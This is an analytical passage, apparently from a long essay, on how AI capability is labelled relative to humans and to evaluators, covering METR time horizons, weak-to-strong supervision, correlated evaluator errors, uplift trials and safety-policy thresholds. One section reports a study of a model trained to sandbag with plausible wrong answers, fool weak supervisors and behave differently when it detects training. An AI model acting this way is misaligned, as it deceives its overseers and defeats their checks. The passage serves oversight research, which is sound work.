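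The company claiming human-level performance often chooses the tasks that define it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls definitions based on human performance unstable because the claimant can enlarge or narrow the task set after seeing the results. The result may still be accurate for the tasks tested. The paper considers the best defence of such definitions to be practical. If a system does expert-grade work across a wide range of paid jobs, it seems pedantic to insist that it lacks some further ingredient of general intelligence.

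Google DeepMind has used one of the levels to set the scope of its safety research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for Exceptional AGI, at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and leave the novel risks of superintelligence for later. They expect progress to be gradual enough that they can plan for the next few stages without preparing for arbitrarily capable systems.

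A model at this level would be at least as good as about 99 in 100 skilled adults at most of the tasks, though not superhuman. A typical professional checking its work would therefore already be a weak supervisor. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at human level, and they expect supervision to get harder as the gap widens. Their plan for sufficiently powerful systems uses AI to help with oversight. A percentile also doesn't measure speed or the number of copies, and Shah and colleagues note that merely automating human abilities and running them at much greater speed and scale could produce results beyond what people accomplish.

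### How to test the people

To place a model on a percentile scale, researchers need a human baseline, meaning the scores of people who take the same tests as the model. Morris and colleagues called their classification of example systems approximate because no standard set of tasks existed. Burnell and colleagues describe how to collect the missing human baseline.

Burnell and colleagues want people and models to get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. Tools are hard to match. Internet search turns a test of memory for historical events into a test of searching, but a model without its usual tools isn't the system that people will use. They prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and to give the human participants the same tools. They accept the odd consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone builds better software around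 it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

The protocol covers ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. For each, researchers calculate the share of the human sample that the model outperforms. They should use private questions, so that the model can't have seen the answers in training, and have an independent party check the tests and results. They should also report the uncertainty, because a model's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task.

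Estimating high percentiles reliably takes a large sample. In a sample of 200 people, only two are in the top 1%, so the estimated 99th percentile depends on who happened to take part. Burnell and colleagues say that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability, and that a model at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny.

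Developers often compare models with human specialists, especially in tests of dangerous knowledge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, recommends that developers state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and give another reference point, such as expert judgement.

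Without these details, "better than experts" could mean that a model beat five doctoral students working from memory or fifty senior specialists with a library. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none.

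Some omissions may reflect the cost of doing this well. Three attempts at each of 30 tasks that take 16 hours would need 1,440 hours of skilled work, and more if some attempts failed. Running a model on the same tasks again is much cheaper.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures how long people take to do a task instead of ranking the people. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one task in which a programmer has to process payments and match transactions from different time zones and in different currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

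The version of the method that METR (2026) described in March used about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. Each task has a length, which METR either measured by having people do it or estimated. A model typically attempts each task eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve for the model's chance of success:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

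Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%. The curve depends on the ratio of h to t, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four to eight.

METR's tracker *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80% on METR's original suite. These two figures determine the rest of the curve. At p = 80%, β(log h − log t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. With h = 289 minutes and t = 27 minutes, log h − log t is about 2.37, so β is about 0.58.

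| Length of task for a person | Chance of success implied by the curve |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Opus 4.5's success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at five hours, so a small change in the required success rate changes the horizon a great deal. The model was useful for tasks of several hours if the user could easily check the result and try again, but the limit was under half an hour if the user needed it to be right four times out of five. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but this figure is unreliable because a few faulty tasks in the suite could produce it.

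The main advantage of measuring in human time is that it makes very different models comparable. Ordinary benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and scores on their replacements can't be compared directly with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoided this problem by combining three sets of tasks. The easiest set includes steps that take a software developer one second, and the hardest gives experts eight hours to make progress on a research problem. This let METR plot GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs.

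*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that some models complete with 50% success. It rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Elo ratings could show that each model was better than the last, but not that the tasks models could complete had grown from seconds to hours.

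### How reliable human time is as a unit

Marcus thinks the whole approach rests on a flawed premise, which is that the time an expert needs to solve a problem measures its difficulty. A task can take a person a long time because it involves a lot of typing, or a short time because it relies on common sense that a model lacks.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to test how well human time predicts difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for models than shorter ones. Outside that range, the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time is close to the straight line that METR assumes. It is therefore much easier for a model to progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold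 increases. This partly supports Marcus, but human time is still a reasonable guide to difficulty over most of the range.

The human times are uncertain. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they come from a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much such problems matter. METR averages the times of successful attempts and ignores people who failed, some of whom would presumably have needed longer. Taking failures into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR tested were systematically faster or slower than they should be, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, giving Opus 4.5 a horizon anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours.

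The doubling time, which is how long the best horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in all of these analyses. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon doubles, and the ratio between an old model and a new one stays the same. So the trend in horizons is better established than their absolute level. This helps forecasters more than it helps anyone who wants an absolute label, which depends on the level. The trend could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

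METR's revisions have also changed the figures for AI models that did not themselves change. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger task suite, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). The measured horizon of Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent AI models by up to 20%.

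### Where the yardstick gives out

To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could show where its limit was. METR's estimate of 12 hours for the model had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. METR (2026) reported in February that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. By May, it called any measurement above 16 hours with those tasks unreliable and listed Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours".

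A lower bound is still informative, but it can't distinguish a model that manages two-day tasks from one that manages two-month tasks. The time horizon had been designed to solve the problem of benchmarks on which every new model gets full marks, but it had developed a similar problem.

METR published a new round of measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new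 AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The earlier tasks could hardly have revealed this weakness. Witkin lists limitations that METR had acknowledged: a computer could score every task, none involved working with other agents, and few penalized mistakes or required careful use of a limited resource. Lee makes a similar point about office work, where it may be unclear what needs doing and colleagues may disagree about whether someone has done it well.

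OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a progress report from November, uses data from the company's own staff to estimate how often its coding agents completed real research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents still failed slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, though METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for a model released in February.

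Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that the charts greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam attributes this to benchmark designers choosing tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable, since OpenAI estimated both the length of its tasks and the success rates. METR's chart could also be right about well-specified tasks but a poor guide to work in a research laboratory. Still, anyone who reads "12 hours" as a day and a half of a colleague's ordinary work is probably expecting too much.

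OpenAI's average also combines very different results. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. A single time horizon for "AI research" would be too low for monitoring training runs and too high for writing serving code.

### The human-level researcher as a goal

In 2023 OpenAI used an absolute label to define a research goal. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, announced that it wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", meaning an AI that could study and direct other AI systems about as well as the team and its peers could.

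Leike and Sutskever wrote that existing alignment methods rely on human supervision, and that people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They aimed for a human-level automated researcher because it would be useful enough to take over some of the work, while people might still be able to check what it did. "Human-level" was an absolute label, but it mattered because it indicated how capable the AI was relative to its human evaluators.

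It is hard to say what would have counted as reaching this goal. "Human-level" could mean as good as a new graduate or as good as Sutskever. "Researcher" could mean someone who runs experiments that others designed or someone who chooses which problems are worth years of effort, and models are much better at running experiments. The phrase also doesn't specify a success rate. An AI whose ideas work one time in ten might be an excellent researcher, since most people's research ideas fail too.

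The team could have given the same open problems to the AI and to human researchers, then asked experts to rate the results without knowing which were the AI's. This would probably be the fairest test, but it relies on experts being able to recognise good research. Transformer gives an example from medicine, where a prominent 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease contained clear evidence of fraud, yet researchers cited the theory it supported thousands of times over nearly 20 years. An AI could fool reviewers without intending to. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, told Transformer that models are "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right".

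A test with an answer key avoids this problem but covers much less. Judged by PGR alone, Anthropic's automated researchers were well above human level at alignment research in April 2026, but they were working on a problem with a score they could keep raising.

Leike, who now works at Anthropic, has since described the goal as a model that is as good as people at alignment research and "that we trust more than ourselves" to do it well. This adds trust as a second condition. Evidence that the model matches human researchers would not show that it is trustworthy, and an AI that can do original work on deception would fail any test of whether it is too weak to scheme.

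On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached a more modest goal, an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that works under human direction, with people setting the priorities, and carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition specifies the kind of task, its length and the help available, which the 2023 goal did not. It also describes tasks more than people. "Intern" suggests a beginner, but OpenAI measures the length of the tasks by how long they would take a skilled researcher.

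The definition still doesn't state how often the system has to succeed or how much direction it may receive, and OpenAI judged the result by its own measurements. The result probably depended heavily on direction from people. If agents working alone completed only 35% of tasks of four to eight hours in October, they can hardly have been reliable at tasks of several days without people to correct them. Almost any capable model could eventually finish such a task with enough correction, so the definition has to state how much help is allowed.

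A model may also have large effects before it qualifies as a human-level researcher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and mostly used the models as assistants. Someone who waited for a human-level researcher before concluding that AI was speeding up its own development would have missed this acceleration. OpenAI's next goal, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, is again much closer to the 2023 wording than to the intern's.

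### Uneven abilities and work beyond human reach

Human performance is a misleading standard if people assume that a model has the other abilities of a person with the same score. Someone who reads well can usually also follow instructions and notice when a text makes no sense. According to Second Thoughts, language models had exceeded human performance on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

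Burnell and colleagues report a percentile for each of ten cognitive faculties instead of a single overall percentile. They think a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do, so the weakest score is as important as the average. They call human ability a key reference point, and argue that a system with all of people's cognitive abilities would be a historic milestone and have countless uses. But they acknowledge that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in practice, and that a good profile does not replace testing a system on the job it will do.

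Human performance is a less useful standard once models are better than people. Stockfish is already in the top category of the 2023 scale, and a program that beat it every time would get the same label. Time horizons have a similar limit. If nobody has completed a task, METR can only estimate how long it would take a person, and it can't wait ten years for a baseline on a ten-year project. Some abilities also have no human counterpart. Burnell and colleagues give the example of perception by lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and expect that later versions of their list will have to include such abilities.

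In some fields, researchers can still measure progress beyond human ability because they can check results without relying on human opinion. Chess programs can play each other, and laboratories can check a predicted protein structure by experiment. The results rank superhuman systems well, though no longer by comparison with humans.

Research strategy and philosophy mostly lack such a check. Suppose researchers score a model's judgement of philosophical arguments by how closely it agrees with a panel of experts. A model with worse judgement than the panel would lose points for its mistakes, but a model with better judgement would also lose points wherever it was right and the panel was wrong. Both might score 80%, and the panel could not tell which model had better judgement.

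## What a relative label leaves out about danger

If an evaluator and the model it checks both become more capable by the same amount, their relative labels don't change, because the evaluator is still the weaker model. But the stronger model can now do things it couldn't do before, and some of them may be harmful.

The harm a developer should expect from a single harmful attempt depends on two quantities:

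expected harm = (1 − c) × D

Here c is the chance that the evaluator catches the attempt, and D is the damage the attempt does if the evaluator misses it. The capability gap mainly affects c, while D depends on what the evaluated model can do and what it has access to.

Suppose the capability gap between model and evaluator never changes, and the evaluator catches 90% of harmful attempts. An early model that gets past the evaluator might corrupt some test files, which cost $100 to restore, so the expected harm is $10 per attempt. A later model might break into another company's servers and do $1 million of damage, so the expected harm is $100,000 per attempt. To bring that down to $10, the later evaluator would have to catch all but one attempt in 100,000.

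How reliable an evaluator needs to be depends on how much harm a failure would cause. Engels and colleagues point out that other dangerous technologies have numerical safety limits. They cite US standards that require a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour for aircraft and a rate of core damage below one in 10,000 per year for nuclear reactors. Washing machines can break down far more often without needing such a standard, because a breakdown does little harm.

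c could rise above or fall below the assumed 90%, because the lines fitted to the oversight games imply that an evaluator's chances at a constant gap can rise or fall as both models improve. But c would have to rise a great deal to offset a ten-thousandfold increase in damage.

### "Strong" has drifted away from the frontier

The strong student in OpenAI's main language experiments in 2023 was GPT-4, the largest model the company used. The strong model in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment was a Qwen model with four billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop.

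Wen and colleagues had sensible reasons for choosing it. They wanted a substantial gap between the two models, a weak model that did better than random guessing, and models small enough that each training run would take less than two hours. None of these reasons depended on how the strong model compared with the best models of 2026.

The word "strong" already covered different levels of capability in 2023. When OpenAI illustrated its main results, the strong student was GPT-4 for language tasks and chess, but a GPT-3.5-level model for reward modelling.

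A reader who takes "strong" to mean "close to the best AI available" would be roughly right about the 2023 paper but badly wrong about the 2026 one. They might expect the 2026 results to apply to frontier models, though the inconclusive trial on Claude Sonnet 4 gives little reason to assume that. They might also think the experiment involved a dangerous model. AI companies that want to know when a model has become dangerous don't use relative labels. They use capability thresholds, which don't depend on who is supervising.

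### A student that isn't trying

A model is labeled a strong student because of what it could do if trained well, so a model that could do the work but chooses not to would get the same label. OpenAI's experiments assume that the student is trying. In 2026, Ryd and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't.

The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes a study by researchers from Redwood Research, Anthropic, the University of Oxford and MATS, a research training programme. One team prepared a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that gave plausible but deliberately wrong answers in up to 90% of cases. A second team tried to recover the model's real ability with the help of less capable supervisors, GPT-4o mini and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The second team also had ten answers that it knew were correct.

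The tasks were Olympiad mathematics, difficult science questions and programming problems. The results below are shares of the model's true ability, not PGRs, which count only improvement beyond the supervisor.

| Training | Ability recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the better supervisor's answers | 85–94% |
| Fine-tuning on the weaker supervisor's answers | 40% on mathematics |
| Fine-tuning on the ten correct answers alone | 83–99% |
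| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost no gain in nearly all mathematics runs |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 88–99%, even with the weaker supervisor |

Reinforcement learning alone failed because the student learned to write wrong answers that convinced its supervisor. When the researchers rewarded the student only on the ten verified problems, it attempted correct answers so rarely that there was almost nothing to reward. Fine-tuning the student beforehand got it to attempt correct answers, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen that behaviour.

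This is encouraging, since a supervisor far weaker than its student was good enough when the training was right. The ten correct answers also worked surprisingly well. A developer might manage to check ten problems very carefully even where checking is slow and expensive.

The results got much worse when the student could tell whether it was in training or in use. With the weaker supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, fine-tuning reduced the underperformance, but reinforcement learning then partly brought it back because the student learned to answer correctly in training and kept its ability to underperform elsewhere. The student now knew more about its own situation, though the gap between it and the supervisor was no wider than before. Such knowledge is one of the abilities that make a model hard to trust.

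Researchers made these students underperform, and the habit may be shallower than one a model developed by itself. The tasks were also short, and a long programming or research project offers many more chances for subtle sabotage. On the other hand, the team that prepared the student knew exactly how the other team would train it and could plan for that, which made recovery harder than it might otherwise be.

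### Mistakes that both models make

An honest evaluator will miss another model's error if it would have made the same one itself. How often this happens depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap, which their accuracy scores don't show.

Suppose two models answer the same 10,000 true-or-false questions. The evaluated model gets 90% right and the evaluator gets 80% right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the evaluator will also be wrong on roughly 200 of the 1,000 questions the evaluated model gets wrong, and it has a chance of catching the other 800 mistakes. If their mistakes overlap heavily, the evaluator might be wrong on 800 of those questions and have a chance of catching only 200 mistakes. The evaluator is weaker by 10 percentage points in both cases.

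Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap with a score they call CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with these accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. In the example, both would be right on 72% of questions (0.9 × 0.8) and both wrong on 2% (0.1 × 0.2), so they would agree on 74%. When their mistakes overlap heavily, both are right on 78% and both wrong on 8%, so they agree on 86%. The similarity is the agreement above chance (86% − 74%) divided by the most it could be (100% − 74%), which is 0.12/0.26, or about 0.46. It is zero when the mistakes are unrelated. On questions with more than two options, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities each model gives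 to the options, so a confident answer and a near guess don't count as the same.

The researchers used CAPA to study models as judges. Nine models judged whether answers from 39 models were right, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, at 51% against 41%. The effect was greater for smaller judges, which is a problem for developers who rely on small models because they are easier to trust.

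Similarity also affected weak-to-strong training. Goel and colleagues had four models with one to three billion parameters supervise three models with seven to nine billion, on 15 of the tasks OpenAI had used. These were the average scores:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1 |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2 |
| Strong student after training on weak labels | 82.5 |
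| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3 |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also learned everything the supervisor knew | 89.2 |

The weak supervisors started out ahead because they had already been trained on the tasks. The students improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed from their supervisor's. Differences in accuracy explained much of this pattern, but a weaker relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap (a correlation of −0.35, compared with −0.85 before). Two students with the same accuracy gap from their supervisors can therefore improve by different amounts after the same training.

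A supervisor that is weaker overall can still have knowledge that the student lacks. The last row of the table covers questions that the weak supervisor answered correctly but the strong model got wrong, even after training on correct labels. The student answered 42.2% of these correctly, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge it picked up from the supervisor. Luck probably explains some of it, because each question has only two possible answers. The average scores imply a PGR of about 0.46 with the usual ceiling of 86.3%, or about 0.33 with the higher ceiling.

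The finding that matters most for danger is that the mistakes of more accurate models overlap more. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar trend with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It also finds more overlap between models that share a developer or a base architecture.

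If this trend continues, improving the evaluator and the evaluated model equally would leave the gap between them unchanged, but they would also share more blind spots. In the formula for expected harm, c could fall while D rises.

The evidence is correlational and comes from experiments with multiple-choice questions. To show that similarity causes poor oversight, researchers would need to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and Goel and colleagues say that nobody has found a way to do this. They also have only preliminary ideas about why models' mistakes converge. Harder questions don't seem to explain the convergence, and the trend is stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

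Using several evaluators helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry as much information is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, the result is 10/2.89, or about 3.5. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis had treated the judges' errors as independent.

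Choosing a different kind of evaluator may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors between language models and a separate class of automated judge, though it tested only two products of that class. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to identify the mistakes the judges share before relying on their votes. This takes little work, but it again requires someone who knows the right answers.

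### What a person can do with the model

A relative label compares the evaluator with the evaluated model and leaves out the person who uses the model. For misuse, the important question is how much more harm that person can do with the model than without it, a difference researchers call uplift.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of uplift in 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, and had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet but no language models, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

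Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people with the internet alone (6.6%). This difference is far too small to be significant. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant in the full analysis either.

The models in the trial may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, people with models were also more likely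 to reach the step.

An absolute label would also have been a poor guide to this result. Leading models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, so "expert-level" would have fairly described their scores. But experts wrote the benchmark questions, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, the models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

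Uplift therefore depends on the user as well as the model. A trained biologist might gain more from the same model than a beginner, or gain nothing because she already knows the information it provides. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools and more practised users could all increase the effect.

A stronger or weaker evaluator would not have changed what these people could do with the models' answers. An evaluator that monitors conversations can sometimes spot a dangerous request and block the reply, and a more capable one will probably do this better. But if someone downloads an open model and runs it privately, there may be no evaluator to compare the model with, so a relative label doesn't apply.

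### Ability and gap together

Absolute labels have the opposite weakness, because they don't indicate whether anyone can check the model's work. A model labeled expert-level at programming is fairly easy to supervise if the reviewer is also an expert and has enough time, but the same model could hide almost anything from a beginner.

The table below uses an invented scale of general ability from 0 to 100, where a model that scores above 70 can do serious damage.

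| Evaluated model | Evaluator | What the relative label reveals | What the absolute label reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (low ability) | 25 (small gap) | The evaluator can probably follow most of the work | The model is probably too limited to do serious damage |
| 30 (low ability) | 5 (large gap) | The evaluator will probably miss a lot | The model is probably too limited to do serious damage |
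| 90 (high ability) | 85 (small gap) | The evaluator can probably follow most of the work | The model could do serious damage |
| 90 (high ability) | 65 (large gap) | The evaluator will probably miss a lot | The model could do serious damage |

Identifying a row requires both the size of the gap and the model's ability. The gap alone doesn't distinguish the first row from the third or the second from the fourth, and the model's ability alone doesn't distinguish the first from the second or the third from the fourth. A plain label such as "weak supervisor" gives even less information, because it indicates which of the two models is more capable but not by how much.

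The pair at 30 and 5 resembles a typical weak-to-strong experiment. The evaluator makes many mistakes, but they do little harm, and researchers can learn from them. Such experiments are meant to prepare for situations like the pair at 90 and 65, in which a model could do great harm and its evaluator often wouldn't notice.

The pair scoring 90 and 85 is the easiest to misjudge because the small gap seems reassuring. An evaluator that scores 85 is probably capable of scheming, so a developer couldn't trust it on the grounds that it is too weak to scheme. It may also share many of the evaluated model's mistakes, especially if the same company built both. An evaluator scoring 65 might be safer if there were good evidence that it was trustworthy, even though it would understand less.

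The pair at 30 and 25 is the least worrying, but general ability is only a rough guide to danger. A model with a low overall score might be unusually good at one harmful task, or it might control something important and break it by accident.

### What the defence of relative labels answers

Most researchers who use relative labels deliberately leave out the level of danger so that they can run experiments before dangerous models exist. If they could test a method only on a dangerous model, the first failure could be catastrophic.

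OpenAI's weak-to-strong setup works for any task with a suitable measure of performance, and it could be useful well before anyone builds a superhuman model. OpenAI's example is aligning GPT-4 with supervision from a GPT-3-level model, which would make aligning existing models more convenient.

For research, this is a good answer to the objection about equal improvements. Harmless models can stand in for dangerous ones only because the labels don't depend on the absolute level of capability. But it doesn't help a developer decide whether a particular model is safe to release, since D could be anything.

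Even in research, the answer depends on the mechanism working in roughly the same way at higher levels of ability. There is some reason to doubt that it will, because mistakes seem to overlap more as ability grows. OpenAI itself says that good benchmark results won't justify relying on these methods when the stakes are high, and that researchers need to understand when and why the methods work. It lists as an open question whether anyone can reliably predict a method's errors across many orders of magnitude.

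Researchers can partly deal with disposition by building it into the experiment. Ryd and colleagues kept the weak supervisor and the strong student but made the student underperform, and found which kinds of training could correct the underperformance. Their result can't show whether a model that came to underperform in some other way would respond to the same training.

Shared errors are easier to deal with, because anyone who has both models' answers can measure the overlap. Goel and colleagues want developers to publish models' answers to individual questions alongside their overall scores, which would let others calculate how similar any two models are. Publishing these answers wouldn't show how much a future model's mistakes will overlap with a human supervisor's.

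The defence doesn't help with misuse. Experiments on two models can't measure how much a model adds to a person's abilities, so researchers have to recruit people and give some of them the model, as Hong and colleagues did.

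## Relative and absolute labels in AI developers' safety documents

OpenAI announced its weak-to-strong experiments to general readers in December 2023. Comparing the announcement with the technical paper shows which qualifications OpenAI kept for that audience.

OpenAI begins the announcement by claiming that a GPT-2-level model can elicit "most of GPT-4's capabilities", close to the level of GPT-3.5. In the paper's abstract, OpenAI limits this result to language tasks and explains that it required the confidence loss. The announcement includes both conditions only further down, next to a lower estimate of the student's usual level, between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. "Most" presumably refers to the performance gap recovered (PGR) of nearly 80%, which is a share of the performance gap between two models, not of everything GPT-4 can do.

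| Qualification in the research | In the announcement |
|---|---|
| The best method for language tasks fails on reward modelling | Present, but without any figures |
| Training on human feedback may scale poorly to superhuman models | Present |
| Future models may copy human errors more easily | Present |
| Today's models have already learned from human-level work | Missing |
| The confidence loss can do harm when the two models are close in size | Missing |
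| Finding the best point to stop training took correct answers | Missing, though early stopping appears as a promising approach |

In its announcement, OpenAI kept the paper's warnings that matter most to a general reader and made clear that "weak" is a relative label. But it changed the paper's question from how weak supervisors can control much smarter models to how they can "trust and control" them. The experiments measured the students' accuracy and gave no evidence about whether a student was scheming, so they have little bearing on trust.

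### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

AI developers publish safety policies that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what these policies share, including conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate and tests meant to bring out a model's full capabilities.

The thresholds in these policies are mostly absolute. To argue that its safeguards are good enough, a company often relies on a comparison with an evaluator, an attacker or an earlier model. There are exceptions, since some thresholds are relative and some safeguard arguments don't rely on such a comparison.

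The first three thresholds below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July. CB-1 and CB-2 are short names for its two thresholds on chemical and biological weapons, and ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of safeguards. The last threshold comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Threshold | Standard of comparison | What decides it | What follows |
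|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1, known types of weapon | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Whether the model significantly helps them make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | ASL-3 safeguards, including filters and access controls |
| CB-2, novel weapons | A few hundred world-leading specialists | Whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of such a specialist | Equally strong safeguards for a wider range of uses |
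| Automated R&D | Anthropic's research staff, or the past rate of AI progress | Whether models could replace the whole staff at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Ambitious security research and logs of all critical development work |
| Critical, cybersecurity | Well-protected computer systems | Whether the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many of them without step-by-step guidance | Stricter isolation and monitoring |

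None of these thresholds mentions the evaluator, so all four are absolute.

CB-1 and CB-2 are defined by how much a model helps different groups of people, so a model can cross one and not the other. For example, a model might make a science graduate seriously dangerous but give little help to a team of recent PhDs with millions of dollars.

OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. According to Axios, the company had already slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, and it limited the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Google DeepMind's policy uses "alert thresholds". *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison of company plans, quotes the policy's rule that when a threshold is reached, the response plan goes to the company's governance bodies for approval, so the immediate result is a decision rather than a fixed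 list of safeguards.

### Who decides whether a model has crossed

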